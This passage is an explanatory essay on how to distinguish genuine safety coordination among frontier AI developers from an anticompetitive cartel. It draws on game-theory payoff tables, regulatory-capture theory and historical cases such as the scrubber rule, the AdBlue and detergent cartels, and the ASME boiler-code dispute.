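# How to tell safety coordination among leading AI developers from a cartel

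## Why a safety agreement among rivals is hard to tell from a cartel

Safety coordination is hard to tell from a cartel because in both, rival companies agree to hold something back. AI developers coordinate on safety to reduce a danger that none of them would reduce enough alone, whereas cartel members act together to profit at other people's expense, usually by supplying less or charging more. The question arises above all for frontier developers, the companies that train AI models at or near the highest level of capability reached so far. They are few and compete hard, and several of their leaders warn that the technology could cause a catastrophe. Antitrust law (called competition law outside the United States) restricts what rivals may agree on, so an agreement that looks prudent to a safety researcher may look unlawful to a competition lawyer, and either may be right.

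One existing agreement fits the description of both a safety agreement and a cartel. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies, among them Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI and xAI, signed voluntary commitments. The safety reading rests on the text in AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), under which each signatory sets thresholds at which a model's risks become intolerable and promises not to develop or deploy the model if it cannot keep the risks below them. Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Seoul Summit* reports that Yoshua Bengio, a leading AI researcher, welcomed the promise to halt dangerous models.

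A competition lawyer could describe the same document as an agreement among sixteen competitors on when to keep their strongest products off the market. The companies write the thresholds themselves and promise to work toward sharing information. A newcomer that wants to count as responsible must pay for the same risk assessments, adversarial testing and security as Google. This reading is weaker because each company picks its own thresholds, so none can rely on the others to stop at the same point. But that is also the main weakness of the commitments as a safety measure. A common limit that is binding and checked would fix it, but a cartel would need the same kind of limit.

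### Two games with the same structure

Safety agreements resemble cartels in structure as well as wording. In *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development*, Askell, Brundage and Hadfield (2019) described a race to the bottom on safety as a collective action problem in which every company would be better off if all cooperated, yet each expects to gain by defecting. They pointed out that a price war is also a collective action problem, but one that mostly benefits consumers.

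Suppose that developers A and B compete for a market worth 100. If both take care, the chance of a disaster that destroys the market is 10 percent. If one of them cuts its safety work the chance is 25 percent, and if both do it is 40 percent. Developers that behave alike have equal chances of winning the market, but one that cuts safety alone wins it four times out of five, provided no disaster comes first. A disaster also costs everyone outside the two companies 1,000. The expected results are:

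| | B takes care | B cuts safety |
|---|---|---|
| **A takes care** | A 45, B 45; outsiders −100 | A 15, B 60; outsiders −250 |
| **A cuts safety** | A 60, B 15; outsiders −250 | A 30, B 30; outsiders −400 |

A earns more by cutting safety whatever B does. If B takes care, A earns 60 instead of 45, and if B cuts safety too, A earns 30 instead of 15. B has the same incentive, so both cut safety and earn 30. A binding agreement to take care would raise each one's earnings to 45 and lower the expected loss to outsiders from 400 to 100.

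Now suppose A and B sell an ordinary, harmless product that costs nothing to make. The price is 12 minus the total units on sale, and each seller offers either 3 units or 4. The customers' figure is their surplus, meaning what the units are worth to them minus what they pay.

| | B sells 3 | B sells 4 |
|---|---|---|
| **A sells 3** | A 18, B 18; customers 18 | A 15, B 20; customers 24.5 |
| **A sells 4** | A 20, B 15; customers 24.5 | A 16, B 16; customers 32 |

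Again, each seller does better by not cooperating, whatever the other does, but both do worse if neither cooperates than if both do. Economists call this a prisoner's dilemma. If the two sellers agreed to sell 3 units each, they would earn 4 more in total and their customers would lose 14.

A and B rank the outcomes in the same order in both tables. In both, they want an agreement and fear that the other side will break it, so only the third number in each cell distinguishes the two games. The same conditions also help both kinds of agreement last. Askell and colleagues list five that favor cooperation on safety, including trust that the other side will comply and little to gain from betraying it, and each would stabilize a price-fixing ring just as well.

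A real slowdown makes customers wait longer for better models, but it also reduces the danger to everyone. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) gives illustrative numbers for three developers in a period when AI speeds up AI research. If they race, they finish in 18 months with a 75 percent chance of catastrophe; under a common limit on research, they take 69 months and the chance falls to about 4 percent. Gan chose the limit that maximizes the developers' joint payoff, leaving out consumers and losses to anyone else. A plan that serves the developers' joint interest, as a cartel does, can therefore also spare outsiders a disaster. The contest for commercial leadership, the rivalry that antitrust law protects, accounts for about 65 percent of the difference in risk, or 44 percent if the chance of catastrophe at full speed is 25 percent. All these figures rest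 on a scenario, not on measured risk.

Much therefore depends on how large the danger is. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) shows this with a simple game. Two players who always choose the unsafe option earn 68 each before counting the risk of losing everything, while two who always play safe earn 59 each. Both do better by playing safe only if that risk exceeds 9/68, or about 13 percent. Below that level, two developers interested only in profit have no safety reason to want a pact, so if they seem eager for one, an observer should look for another reason.

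Rival developers may slow down at the same time without having agreed to. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two profit-seeking firms that watch each other's progress while safety research advances at a fixed rate. The firms race when the danger is low and may either race or hold back when it is intermediate. When it is high, only restraint is stable. Restraint is harder to sustain the longer a firm can conceal a lead, so honest developers have a reason to want to see inside one another's laboratories. Members of a cartel also want to see inside, to catch anyone who breaks the agreement.

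### Four kinds of coordination and three of exclusion

Coordination on safety takes four main forms, listed here from least to most risky for competition. The first is sharing information about dangers, such as a newly found way around a model's safeguards or an accident that nearly happened. In 2014 the two US antitrust agencies, the Department of Justice and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), said that sharing technical information about cyber threats was highly unlikely to reduce competition. Brookings' *With AI, we need both competition and safety* (2024) proposes the same treatment for AI, as long as companies don't share prices or business plans. In practice, safety information can be hard to separate from business information, because competitors who learn that an unreleased model has failed a test also learn that the model exists and may be late.

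Joint testing and research bring rivals into closer contact. In 2025 OpenAI and Anthropic each ran its own safety tests on the other's public models. *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (Felstead, 2025) favors extending this practice to earlier stages of development. Earlier testing would catch dangers sooner, but the access it requires would also show each company what its rival is about to sell. The paper's list of possible collaborations also includes pooled computing power and jointly built test models, which can help smaller developers or replace research that companies would otherwise have done in competition.

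Common standards shape what every company must do, including companies that had no part in writing them. A standard can stop a developer from winning customers by skipping tests, but it can also match the existing practices of the companies that wrote it. One antitrust expert quoted in the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) recalled a long history of industries "setting anticompetitive standards under color of safety justifications".

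Agreed limits on capability or pace carry the greatest antitrust risk. They include a coordinated pause, in which developers stop specified training or releases until they meet safety conditions, and pacing, which slows capability gains without stopping them. The restriction on competition is itself the safety measure, so the parties cannot remove it and keep the safety benefit. Felstead sees a serious risk that US courts would condemn a contract to pause under the per se rule, which makes some agreements, such as price fixing, illegal without proof of actual harm. Courts judge most other agreements under the rule of reason, weighing harm to competition against benefits to it. Companies that want more certainty than either rule offers ask for a safe harbor, which protects cooperation that meets defined conditions from some or all antitrust liability.

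An agreement among rivals can harm competition in three ways. One is output restriction, in which rivals agree to supply less than they would if they competed, or to supply it later or at lower quality. In AI, that means slower capability gains and delayed releases, and customers bear the loss.

A company can gain from a rule that raises its rivals' costs if the rule burdens them more than it burdens the company itself. If a mandatory battery of safety tests costs $10 million, a developer with $10 billion in revenue spends a thousandth of it on the tests, while a start-up with $50 million spends a fifth. The tests may still be worth having, but the large developer also has a competitive reason to support them, and may prefer an expensive test to a cheap one that works equally well. Andrew Ferguson, the chairman of the FTC, suspects a similar motive in companies that ask for both regulation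 and an antitrust exemption. He thinks they want "barriers to entry that will insulate their incumbency from challenge" (Godoy, 2026, *FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions*). He inferred this from the pairing of the two requests, and did not point to a particular rule that would keep a particular challenger out. The Trump administration later called the exemption bid "moat-digging", according to Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*.

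Denying access or membership is more direct. A group of developers may share threat reports, testing tools or approved assessors and refuse them to others. If customers or regulators then treat membership as proof of safety, an excluded company loses business however safe its models are. But the group may have a sound reason for keeping some companies out, since a detailed account of how to misuse a model is itself dangerous. An observer needs to know whether an outsider that can keep the secrets can join.

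### Why sincerity does not settle the question

The developers' sincerity is a poor test of whether their agreement is a cartel, because motives are mixed within companies and often within one person. Askell and colleagues note that treating AI companies as pure profit-seekers is a simplification, because some of the people who run, fund and staff them care about their products' effects. An executive may fear a catastrophe and also know that slower progress at the frontier would let the company earn more from its existing models. Coalitions mix motives too. In what the economist Bruce Yandle called an alliance of "Bootleggers and Baptists", one group backs a rule on moral grounds and another backs it for profit.

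Proof of good faith also would not change what happens to outsiders. In the second table, customers lose 14 whether the sellers are greedy or sincerely believe that a fourth unit is dangerous. A sincere developer can misjudge the danger or prefer a threshold that its own models happen to pass, and a pact signed for profit can still help prevent a disaster.

Four subscribers to AI services sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google after AI leaders called for a joint slowdown in September 2026. Under the plaintiffs' theory, the companies could be honest about their safety concerns and still have broken the law. The plaintiffs do not allege that those concerns are fake, according to *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* (Stan, 2026). They allege that rivals agreed to improve their products more slowly, which makes a paid subscription worth less. They accept a company's right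 to slow down by its own decision, according to *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (Huamani, 2026). They also do not object to companies asking the government for regulation, according to *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (Fortune, 2026).

### Two errors, and who can make them

An observer can mistake genuine safety coordination for a cartel (a false alarm) or a cartel for safety coordination (a false clearance). A false alarm leaves in place the danger that the agreement would have reduced. This can happen without any court ruling, because companies that fear a lawsuit may never start to talk. The US Supreme Court described this risk in *United States v. United States Gypsum Co.*, a criminal antitrust case: businesses unsure of what is illegal may avoid useful conduct that is legal but close to the limit.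 After a false clearance, customers pay more for less and challengers stay out of the market. Safety may also suffer if the excluded company had the better method. One of the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's experts feared a longer-lasting harm, that other industries will offer their own excuses for suppressing competition once agencies accept safety as one.

Whether to clear an agreement depends on how likely it is to be genuine and how much harm each error would do. Let D be the harm from blocking a genuine agreement and C the harm from clearing a cartel. If an observer puts the probability that an agreement is genuine at p, the expected harm is pD from blocking it and (1 − p)C from clearing it, so clearing is better when p is greater than C/(C + D). If D is ten times C, that threshold is one in eleven, or about 9 percent. Companies that can plausibly claim their agreement would help prevent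 a catastrophe therefore face a low threshold, which gives a cartel a strong reason to make that claim. D is smaller, and the threshold higher, if the agreement would do little to reduce the danger or if a less restrictive agreement would reduce it as much.

Different observers are prone to different mistakes. The Justice Department and the FTC can demand internal documents but have limited expertise in AI safety. State attorneys general and private plaintiffs can also sue under US antitrust law. Courts usually hear antitrust disputes after the parties have acted, and they see the evidence each side chooses to present. Rival developers understand the technology best but have their own interests at stake. A rival outside the agreement gains customers if the members only reduce supply, but is harmed if they raise its costs or shut it out. Its complaint is therefore stronger evidence that the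 agreement excludes rivals than its silence is that the agreement is innocent. The public sees little beyond the published terms and what executives choose to announce.

Sometimes the leaders who coordinate are governments. At the end of the Seoul summit, 27 nations agreed to develop shared risk thresholds for frontier AI, according to the UK government's *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks*. Antitrust law largely does not apply to agreements between states, and Felstead notes that companies do not violate it when they pause because a law requires them to. Governments can still face payoffs similar to those of competing companies, and Fudenberg and Koh suggest that their model of two firms may also describe competition between the United States and China. Two leading states could agree on a limit that averts a disaster, or on one that keeps every other country behind them. A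 country left behind would have no antitrust court where it could challenge the agreement.

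## How Bootleggers and Baptists come to back the same rule

Companies can ask a government to impose a common limit instead of agreeing on one among themselves. Yandle's *Bootleggers and Baptists* (1983) explains how people who want less danger and people who want more profit come to ask for the same rule. Yandle was executive director of the FTC when it was published. In 1976 he had taken a job reviewing proposed federal regulations, expecting to teach the regulators some economics. He was puzzled to find that many of them already knew it, and that people from the regulated industries sometimes feared he would succeed in getting rid of costly rules.

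Bruce Yandle's explanation takes its name from laws that close bars and liquor stores on Sundays. Baptists support these laws on moral grounds. Bootleggers, who sell liquor illegally, support them because legal sellers are closed that day. Regulators are content too, since the law is easy to administer.

Yandle's later article, *Bootleggers and Baptists in Retrospect* (1999), describes what each group contributes. Baptists provide a moral case that politicians can repeat in public, and they watch for violations so the bootleggers don't have to. Bootleggers provide money and stay out of sight. Yandle thought that neither moral appeals nor campaign contributions would be enough on their own.

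Yandle's most useful prediction is that a profit-seeker's influence on a rule should show more in the rule's form than in its aim. Baptists might support a ban on drinking on Sundays, but bootleggers would not, because they want to reduce competition without reducing drinking. His clues to such influence include requiring a particular technology where requiring a result would do, and setting stricter limits for new plants than for old ones.

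### The scrubber rule

Yandle's best illustration is a rule for new coal-fired power plants that followed from the Clean Air Act Amendments of 1977. The amount of sulfur dioxide a plant releases depends on the coal it burns. *The Clean Air Act, the Electric Utilities, and the Coal Market* (Thomasian 1982), a study for the Congressional Budget Office, estimated that a 500-megawatt plant without controls would release about 92,000 tons a year with high-sulfur coal and under 8,000 with low-sulfur coal. Western coal was generally low in sulfur, unlike Midwestern coal.

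The federal standard of 1971 let a new plant emit up to 1.2 pounds of sulfur dioxide per million British thermal units of coal burned, and its owner could choose how to comply. Most owners chose low-sulfur coal, which threatened the producers of high-sulfur coal. The 1977 amendments also required plants to cut emissions by a set percentage from what the same coal would release without controls, as Resources explained in *Environmental Rule Making in Action*. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) settled on 70 to 90 percent, depending on the coal. In practice, even a plant that burned very clean coal now needed a scrubber, a device that removes sulfur from the flue gas. Scrubbers accounted for about $200 million of the $1 billion cost of a large new plant, according to the Cato Institute. A utility that had to buy one anyway had less reason to pay for shipping clean coal from the West.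 Thomasian wrote that the revision was meant to make high-sulfur coal as attractive to utilities as low-sulfur coal.

High-sulfur coal interests and most environmental groups celebrated the law. Both had wanted the plants to use scrubbers. But when the EPA had to decide how much sulfur the plants must remove, the coal industry and the utilities opposed the environmentalists, according to *EPA bends to industry pressure on coal NSPS*.

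Thomasian's projections for the year 2000, in 1980 dollars, put a price on the form of the rule:

| Standard | Sulfur dioxide from all plants, per year | Cost per extra ton removed, compared with the 1971 standard | Capital cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1971 standard | 22.8 million tons | – | $14.0 billion |
| Scrubber rule | 21.0 million tons | $2,411 | $33.4 billion |
| Same total, with trading between old and new plants | 21.0 million tons | $550 | $14.7 billion |

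The scrubber rule cost more than four times as much per ton as an alternative that would have left the air equally clean. New plants would emit 2.4 million tons less than under the 1971 standard, but total emissions would fall by only 1.8 million, probably because expensive new plants gave utilities a reason to run old ones longer. Ackerman and Hassler called the law a "Multibillion-Dollar Bail-Out for High-Sulfur Coal Producers" in the subtitle of *Clean Coal/Dirty Air* (1981, reissued 2008).

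The rule was not very effective as a bail-out. Thomasian expected the West to produce two-thirds of the nation's coal by 2000 anyway, mainly because western coal was cheaper to mine. The rule lowered projected shipments of western coal to the East from 151 million tons to 127 million, out of national production of 1.9 billion. A rule's design can therefore be much better evidence of who hoped to profit from it than of who did.

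### How a company can profit from a rule that costs it money

Coal producers did not have to buy the scrubbers, but AI developers would have to pay for the tests and licenses that some of them ask for, so it is less obvious how they could profit. In *Raising Rivals' Costs*, Salop and Scheffman (1983) worked out how a company can gain from a measure that raises its own costs. They considered a dominant firm with many small competitors. The demand left to the dominant firm at any price is what customers want to buy minus what the small firms supply. If a measure raises the small firms' costs, they supply less, and the dominant firm can sell the same output at a higher price. It gains if that price rises by more than its own average cost does.

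Suppose the measure raises the small firms' marginal cost (the cost of one more unit) by m and the dominant firm's average cost by a. For each dollar that the price rises, the small firms supply s more units and customers buy d fewer. The dominant firm then gains if

m × s / (s + d) > a.

When customers can easily go elsewhere, d is large and the gain disappears. A US developer would gain little from a rule that burdens its domestic rivals if their customers could switch to a foreign model the rule does not cover.

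Salop and Scheffman compared raising rivals' costs with predatory pricing, in which a firm sells at a loss until its rivals leave the market. Raising rivals' costs requires no initial loss and can be profitable even if every rival survives. They noted that a mandatory product standard may exclude rivals at almost no cost to the firm that wanted it.

A fixed cost, such as a safety test that costs the same regardless of the number of customers, does not change marginal cost, so a small developer that stays in the market has no reason to sell less. The large developer gains only if the cost makes a rival leave or keeps a newcomer out.

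For example, suppose a large developer sells 8 million subscriptions a year and a small one sells 2 million, the most their computing capacity allows. The price is $100, and it would rise by $10 for every million fewer subscriptions sold. The small developer makes a profit of $40 million a year. A regulator can require either of two yearly tests that are equally good at finding dangers. One would cost each developer $5 million, and the other would cost each $50 million.

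| | No test | $5 million test | $50 million test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small developer's profit | $40 million | $35 million | Closes |
| Price of a subscription | $100 | $100 | $120 |
| Change in large developer's profit | – | −$5 million | +$110 million |
| Loss to customers | – | None | $180 million |

The expensive test costs $50 million, which is more than the small developer earns, so the small developer closes. The large developer's average cost rises by $6.25 per subscription, but its price rises by $20. The large developer would gain from any test that costs between $40 million and $160 million, and would gain most from one just expensive enough to close its rival. If the small developer had been earning $60 million, it would have paid for the $50 million test and stayed in the market, and the large developer would have had a good reason to oppose the test.

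Salop and Scheffman found that even a measure that raises every firm's costs equally can raise the industry's profits if barriers keep newcomers out, marginal cost rises more than average cost, and customers have few alternatives. Frontier developers that all accept the same burden are therefore not necessarily making a sacrifice.

A simple limit on output can have a similar effect. In the early 1990s, court decisions and regulations to protect the northern spotted owl closed more than 5 million acres of federal forest to logging. The timber company Weyerhaeuser restricted logging on 320,000 acres of its own, but lumber prices rose sharply and its earnings for one quarter rose 81 percent to $86.6 million, according to a newspaper report that Yandle cited. A developer already selling a strong model could gain in the same way from an agreement that delays newer models.

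### Accusations of capture in AI

In May 2023 Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, asked the US Senate for an agency that would license powerful AI systems and could revoke the licenses. Microsoft and Google soon called for regulation too. Yandle applied his theory to Altman's request in Reason's *AI's Cozy Crony Capitalism*. He allowed that Altman might be sincere, but thought OpenAI could gain a lasting advantage by helping to set standards for everyone else. He also worried about regulatory sandboxes, where companies try out new products under a regulator's supervision, because companies there can learn what their competitors are developing.

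Critics of such proposals usually speak of regulatory capture, in which an industry comes to control the rules or the regulator that should restrain it. *AI safety and regulatory capture* (Metcalf, *AI & Society*, 2025) argues that AI safety has "enormous potential" for capture, describes the harms and injustices that captured rules would cause, and criticizes several proposals for preventing them. According to *Law Proofing the Future* (2026), Metcalf's reasons are that the technology changes quickly, companies know far more about it than regulators do, and a few companies hold most of the resources. These conditions make capture more likely, but they would also make an honest safety rule hard to write, so an observer cannot use them to tell whether a given rule is honest or captured.

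The R Street Institute, a think tank that prefers private governance of AI to regulation, cast AI safety advocates as the Baptists and granted that many are sincere. It traced the bootleggers' motive to competition. The lead in AI had moved among five or six companies, with about ten more close behind, and quality-adjusted prices had fallen by about 80 percent since 2023. Companies under that much pressure have a reason to want rules that hold their rivals back. R Street made a good case that the motive exists, but it named no AI rule that a leading developer had shaped and that had driven a competitor out. It proposed relying on voluntary standards and insurers, which would again raise the question of what rivals may agree on among themselves.

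*A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) also points out that capture does not require anyone to act corruptly. The paper adds that large technology companies have often turned existing rules to their advantage without seeking new ones. Compliance costs alone can give them an advantage. *On Regulating Downstream AI Developers* (2025) warns that high costs could prevent companies that adapt other developers' models from entering the market, or force them out.

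Some remedies lower these costs while keeping the safety measure. *Macro-Prudential AI Governance* (2026) proposes open-source compliance tools, grants for academic and non-profit developers, and requirements that grow with a system's capability, which serve a similar purpose to the size thresholds in many AI laws. A large developer has little reason to oppose these remedies if it wants the rule only for its safety benefit, but strong reason if it wants the rule to keep competitors out.

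### Which companies the rule falls on

Companies can also profit from a safety rule without shutting anyone out. Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari (2025), in *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation*, modeled a generalist, which builds a general-purpose AI model, and a specialist, which adapts it for a particular use. The generalist first chooses how much to invest in safety, and the specialist can then add more. Safer products bring in more revenue, which the two share, but each further step in safety costs more than the last. A regulator can set a minimum level of safety for either company or for both. If they split the revenue equally and have the same costs, the model's formulas give these results:

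| Rule | Safety of the final product | Generalist's profit | Specialist's profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.50 | 0.19 | 0.19 |
| Specialist must reach 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.04 |
| Generalist must reach 0.50 and specialist 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.25 | 0.25 |

A weak rule that applies only to the specialist makes the product less safe than no rule would. Without a rule, the generalist invests in safety because its income rises with the safety of the final product. Once the law forces the specialist to reach 0.40, the generalist can invest nothing and let the specialist pay the whole cost. A large developer that asks lawmakers to regulate the uses of AI but not the underlying models may therefore be asking for a rule that raises its profit and makes the product less safe.

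When the rule covers both companies, safety doubles and both earn more. A promise alone would not have achieved this, because the specialist moves last and would earn more by doing less than it had promised. The law prevents that shortfall, and Laufer and colleagues suggest this may be why some companies openly call for regulation. But their model has no rival generalist for a rule to exclude, and it assumes customers pay for safety. It fits the safety of a medical chatbot better than dangers that fall mostly on people who are not customers.

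### Lobbying to weaken the rules

Leading developers have often pressed for weaker safety rules, whereas we would expect them to press for strict ones if they mainly wanted a barrier to competitors. OpenAI, for example, lobbied to weaken the European Union's AI Act. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) cites OpenAI's argument that even modest compliance requirements could slow progress and so "undermine our national security". *Reverse regulatory capture*, a post on the forum LessWrong, warns that companies can also raise fears of capture to defeat rules they dislike.

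People who study AI policy seem to worry more about weak rules than about rules that act as barriers to entry. Wei, Ezell and colleagues (2024) interviewed 17 experts from universities, government and civil society. The experts mainly feared that industry influence would lead to no regulation, weak regulation, or regulation that overemphasized some goals at the expense of others. In *Big AI's Regulatory Capture*, Birhane, Angius and colleagues (2026) studied 100 articles from around the time of the final negotiations on the AI Act and the AI summits in Britain, South Korea and France. According to the AI Accountability Lab, they found 249 cases that fit known patterns of corporate capture. The count is evidence that such conduct is common, but it does not show how much the conduct changed the rules.

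A company can support some safety rules and oppose others without contradicting itself. A license keeps newcomers out, while strict duties on the largest models fall on the companies that already make them, so a company interested only in profit may want the license and fight the duties. But a company that fears a catastrophe may also fight a law it thinks is badly written, so a single position is weak evidence of motive. A record of supporting rules that burden others and opposing rules that burden itself is much stronger evidence that a company is acting out of self-interest.

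### Whether the theory can fail, and whether profit matters

Yandle's theory can be criticized for fitting any outcome, since it can explain a company's support for a rule as bootlegging and its opposition as protecting profits. Yandle wrote in 1999 that bootleggers and Baptists "are everywhere", and Dudley, drawing on her years in government, called the phenomenon universal in *Bootleggers & Baptists* (2018). Two explanations fit equally well for why the oil company Shell left a business coalition opposed to the Kyoto climate treaty in 1998. Friends of the Earth attributed the departure to public pressure, while Yandle pointed to Shell's interest in selling gas to countries that rely on coal.

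The theory is easier to test when it concerns the form of a rule. If profit-seekers shaped a rule, it should cost more than an alternative that would reduce the danger as much, and the extra cost should fall on people other than its backers. The scrubber rule meets both conditions. It would count against the theory if a large developer supported a rule that burdened it most, or readily accepted a cheaper version that let its rivals stay in the market.

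A more serious objection is that a rule can enrich its backers and still be right. The chemical company DuPont stood to profit from substitutes for the chemicals that the Montreal Protocol phased out, and the treaty still protected the ozone layer. In the example of the two developers, the $50 million test costs customers and the small developer $220 million a year and brings the large developer $110 million, a net loss of $110 million before counting any safety benefit. If the test prevented $1 billion in expected harm and no cheaper test could do the same, it would be well worth having, however much the large developer earned. The rule is bad because the $5 million test finds the same dangers.

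An observer can therefore leave the backers' profits aside and ask whether another rule would reduce the stated danger as much at a lower cost to outsiders. The same question applies to a private agreement, where the outsiders are customers and excluded developers. To answer it, someone has to state the danger precisely enough to compare how much different measures would reduce it. Thomasian could compare alternatives because sulfur dioxide is measured in tons. Dangers from AI have no such common unit, so the comparison will be rougher, but the backers can still explain which cheaper measures they considered and why those would not be enough.

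Suppose several large developers propose requiring a license for advanced models, arguing that these models could help someone make a biological weapon. A test for that ability, free to small developers, might reduce the danger as much and keep fewer of them out of the market. The large developers may have a good objection to the test, for instance that a model could pass it and become dangerous after later changes. If they have none and still insist on the license, the danger of biological weapons does not explain why they prefer it to the test.

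## What past industry agreements on safety turned out to be

Lawsuits, confessions and testimony have revealed how some older agreements on safety or pollution worked, so an observer can compare the companies' stated reasons with what they did. Five of the agreements below harmed, or allegedly harmed, customers or rivals, and four probably benefited the public. One large program seems to have achieved little of what was promised.

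### Carmakers and cleaner exhaust

In the 1960s car exhaust caused about 60 percent of US air pollution, and the federal government encouraged carmakers to develop controls together, according to Time's *Autos Cooperation or Conspiracy*. A 1955 cross-licensing agreement let the companies use one another's patents on control devices. In January 1969 the Justice Department sued General Motors, Ford, Chrysler, American Motors and their trade association, alleging that they had used this cooperation to hold back pollution controls. Pop History Dig dates the alleged conspiracy from 1953 to 1969. According to the opinion in *United States v. Automobile Manufacturers Association*, the charge covered the research, manufacture and installation of the equipment and the purchase of outsiders' patents.

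Such an agreement would have protected the carmakers from regulators as well as from one another. If no company sells a cleaner car, regulators have no proof that anyone can build one. In 1964 California approved exhaust devices from independent manufacturers, which provided some proof. The carmakers then announced that they could fit their own devices to 1966 models, a year earlier than they had said was possible. Meanwhile, doctors were advising some 10,000 people a year to leave the Los Angeles area because of the smog.

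The accusation is plausible, but no court ever tested it. After eight months of negotiation, the companies accepted a consent decree, a court order that settles a case by agreement. It barred them from sharing confidential information on emission controls and from conspiring to present a united front to regulators, according to Environmental Law Reporter's *United States v. Motor Vehicle Manufacturers Association of the United States, Inc* (1982). The companies admitted nothing and paid no fine. Private plaintiffs sued later but conceded in *In re Multidistrict Vehicle Air Pollution* that they were not trying to prove any specific delay. The U.S. District Court for the Central District of California's *Modified Final Judgment* (1982) also came without a trial or any finding of fact.

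Three German car groups later admitted to something similar. Between June 2009 and October 2014, Daimler, BMW and Volkswagen (with its brands Audi and Porsche) held regular technical meetings on selective catalytic reduction (SCR). SCR removes nitrogen oxides from diesel exhaust by injecting a urea solution called AdBlue. Removing more of these gases uses more AdBlue, so the car needs a bigger tank or more frequent refills.

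The companies agreed on tank sizes and on the distance a car should travel between refills, and came to a common view of average consumption. Such figures limit how well a car can clean its exhaust. For example, a 20-liter tank that must last 20,000 kilometers leaves one liter for every 1,000 kilometers, even if the system would clean better with two. According to Cleary Gottlieb's *EU Competition* (2021), the Commission found that the companies had told each other that "none of them would aim at cleaning above the minimum standard". Buyers lost the chance to choose a cleaner car, and everyone else was exposed to more pollution.

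Daimler revealed the cartel and so escaped a fine of about €727 million. Volkswagen and BMW were fined a total of €875 million. The European Commission reduced the fines by 20 percent because it had never before punished a cartel solely for restricting technical development. The Commission did not decide whether the cars met the legal emission limits. It dropped a second charge, about particle filters for petrol cars, because the evidence was too weak.

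The companies had cooperated on much else at the same meetings. In a letter about the case, the European Commission's *Case AT.40178* (2021), the competition department listed eight kinds of cooperation that it saw no reason to pursue:

| Cooperation | Main reasons for leaving it alone |
|---|---|
| Joint software platform for dosing AdBlue | Each company supplied the data for its own models |
| Joint development of liquid SCR systems only | Each could still develop and sell other technologies |
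| Standard filler neck for the tank | Drivers could use any bottle or pump |
| Joint specifications for parts | They set minimum quality, and each company could demand more |
| Quality standards for AdBlue | Producers could sell one product for all the cars |
| Warnings that the tank is running low | Buyers probably don't choose a car for its warnings, and uniform ones help people who switch cars |
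| Planning a network for refills | The cars needed one, and the companies shared demand data only in anonymous, combined form |
| A common position on future laws | It aimed only to influence legislation, and the companies must not use it to coordinate in the market |

None of these eight stopped a company from cleaning its exhaust better than its rivals. A joint minimum for parts lets a company exceed it, whereas the agreement on tanks and ranges worked as a maximum. The closest equivalent in AI would be an agreement on how much safety testing is enough, made so that no developer looks careless beside a more thorough one. A coordinated pause limits model capabilities and leaves developers free to compete on safety, so the case is little evidence for or against a pause.

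### The price cartel inside an environmental program

Detergent makers had a good environmental reason to act together. Concentrated powder needs less material, packaging and transport, but if only one company shrinks its box, shoppers may think it poor value beside larger ones. In 1997 their trade association, A.I.S.E., started a program agreed with the European Commission. Its aims included cutting packaging volume and detergent use per person by 10 percent, according to the Autorité de la concurrence, the French competition authority.

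As the boxes shrank, Henkel, Procter & Gamble and Unilever agreed not to lower their prices. Sometimes they also reduced the number of washes per box. A box that holds 36 washes instead of 40 and sells at the old price costs 11 percent more per wash. Where the number of washes stayed the same, the companies agreed to keep what they saved on materials, packaging and transport. They limited promotions too, and in late 2004 they agreed to raise prices openly in some countries, with the market leader announcing the increase first. The cartel covered eight countries from January 2002 to March 2005.

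The environmental program led readily to coordination on prices. Procter & Gamble told the French authority that, at a January 2001 meeting at the trade association's French branch, four manufacturers made a "transparency agreement" to tell one another their prices and promotions while they introduced the smaller packs. One purpose was to make sure the new packs did not lead to indirect price cuts.

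Insiders exposed the cartel. Henkel ran an internal audit in January 2008, reported its findings and received full immunity. Procter & Gamble and Unilever paid fines totaling €315.2 million. In a related French case, Unilever's lawyers obtained 283 pages of evidence from an employee who had kept them at home.

The environmental benefit was real, though its size is uncertain. A.I.S.E.'s *Compaction of Household Laundry Detergents Has Enabled Significant Environmental Savings* (2019) estimates that the average dose halved between 1997 and 2017 and that Europe saved about 30 million tonnes of detergent. These are the industry's own figures, and they use 1997 doses as the baseline, even though companies would probably have made some of the change anyway as customers moved to liquids.

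The program did not need the cartel. After the cartel ended, A.I.S.E. capped powder at 85 grams per wash in a program that began in 2009, and at 75 grams in one that began in 2012. The Commission also said in its 2011 decision that the environmental objective did not require the companies to coordinate prices, according to WiredGov's *Antitrust*. Judging the program separately from the cartel matters because the tonnes saved did not excuse the price coordination, and condemning the whole program would have given up those savings.

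### Standards turned against a rival

In two American cases, companies used a safety standard to keep a competitor's product out of the market, without fixing prices. Both standards dealt with real dangers. A boiler that runs low on water can explode, so the boiler code of the American Society of Mechanical Engineers (ASME) required a device that cuts off the fuel in time. ASME's codes are advisory, but 46 states had adopted this one.

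McDonnell & Miller had dominated the market for these devices for decades. In 1971 a newcomer, Hydrolevel, won an important McDonnell & Miller customer with a device that included a time delay. John James, a vice president of McDonnell & Miller, was also vice chairman of the ASME subcommittee that interpreted this part of the code. According to the U.S. Supreme Court's *American Society of Mechanical Engineers, Inc. v. Hydrolevel Corp* (1982), James and the subcommittee's chairman, T. R. Hardin, helped draft a letter asking ASME whether a cutoff with a delay met the code, and worded it to get a negative answer. ASME passed the letter to Hardin, who wrote in reply that a delay gave "no positive assurance" that the water would stay above a dangerous level. A full-time ASME employee signed the reply without checking it.

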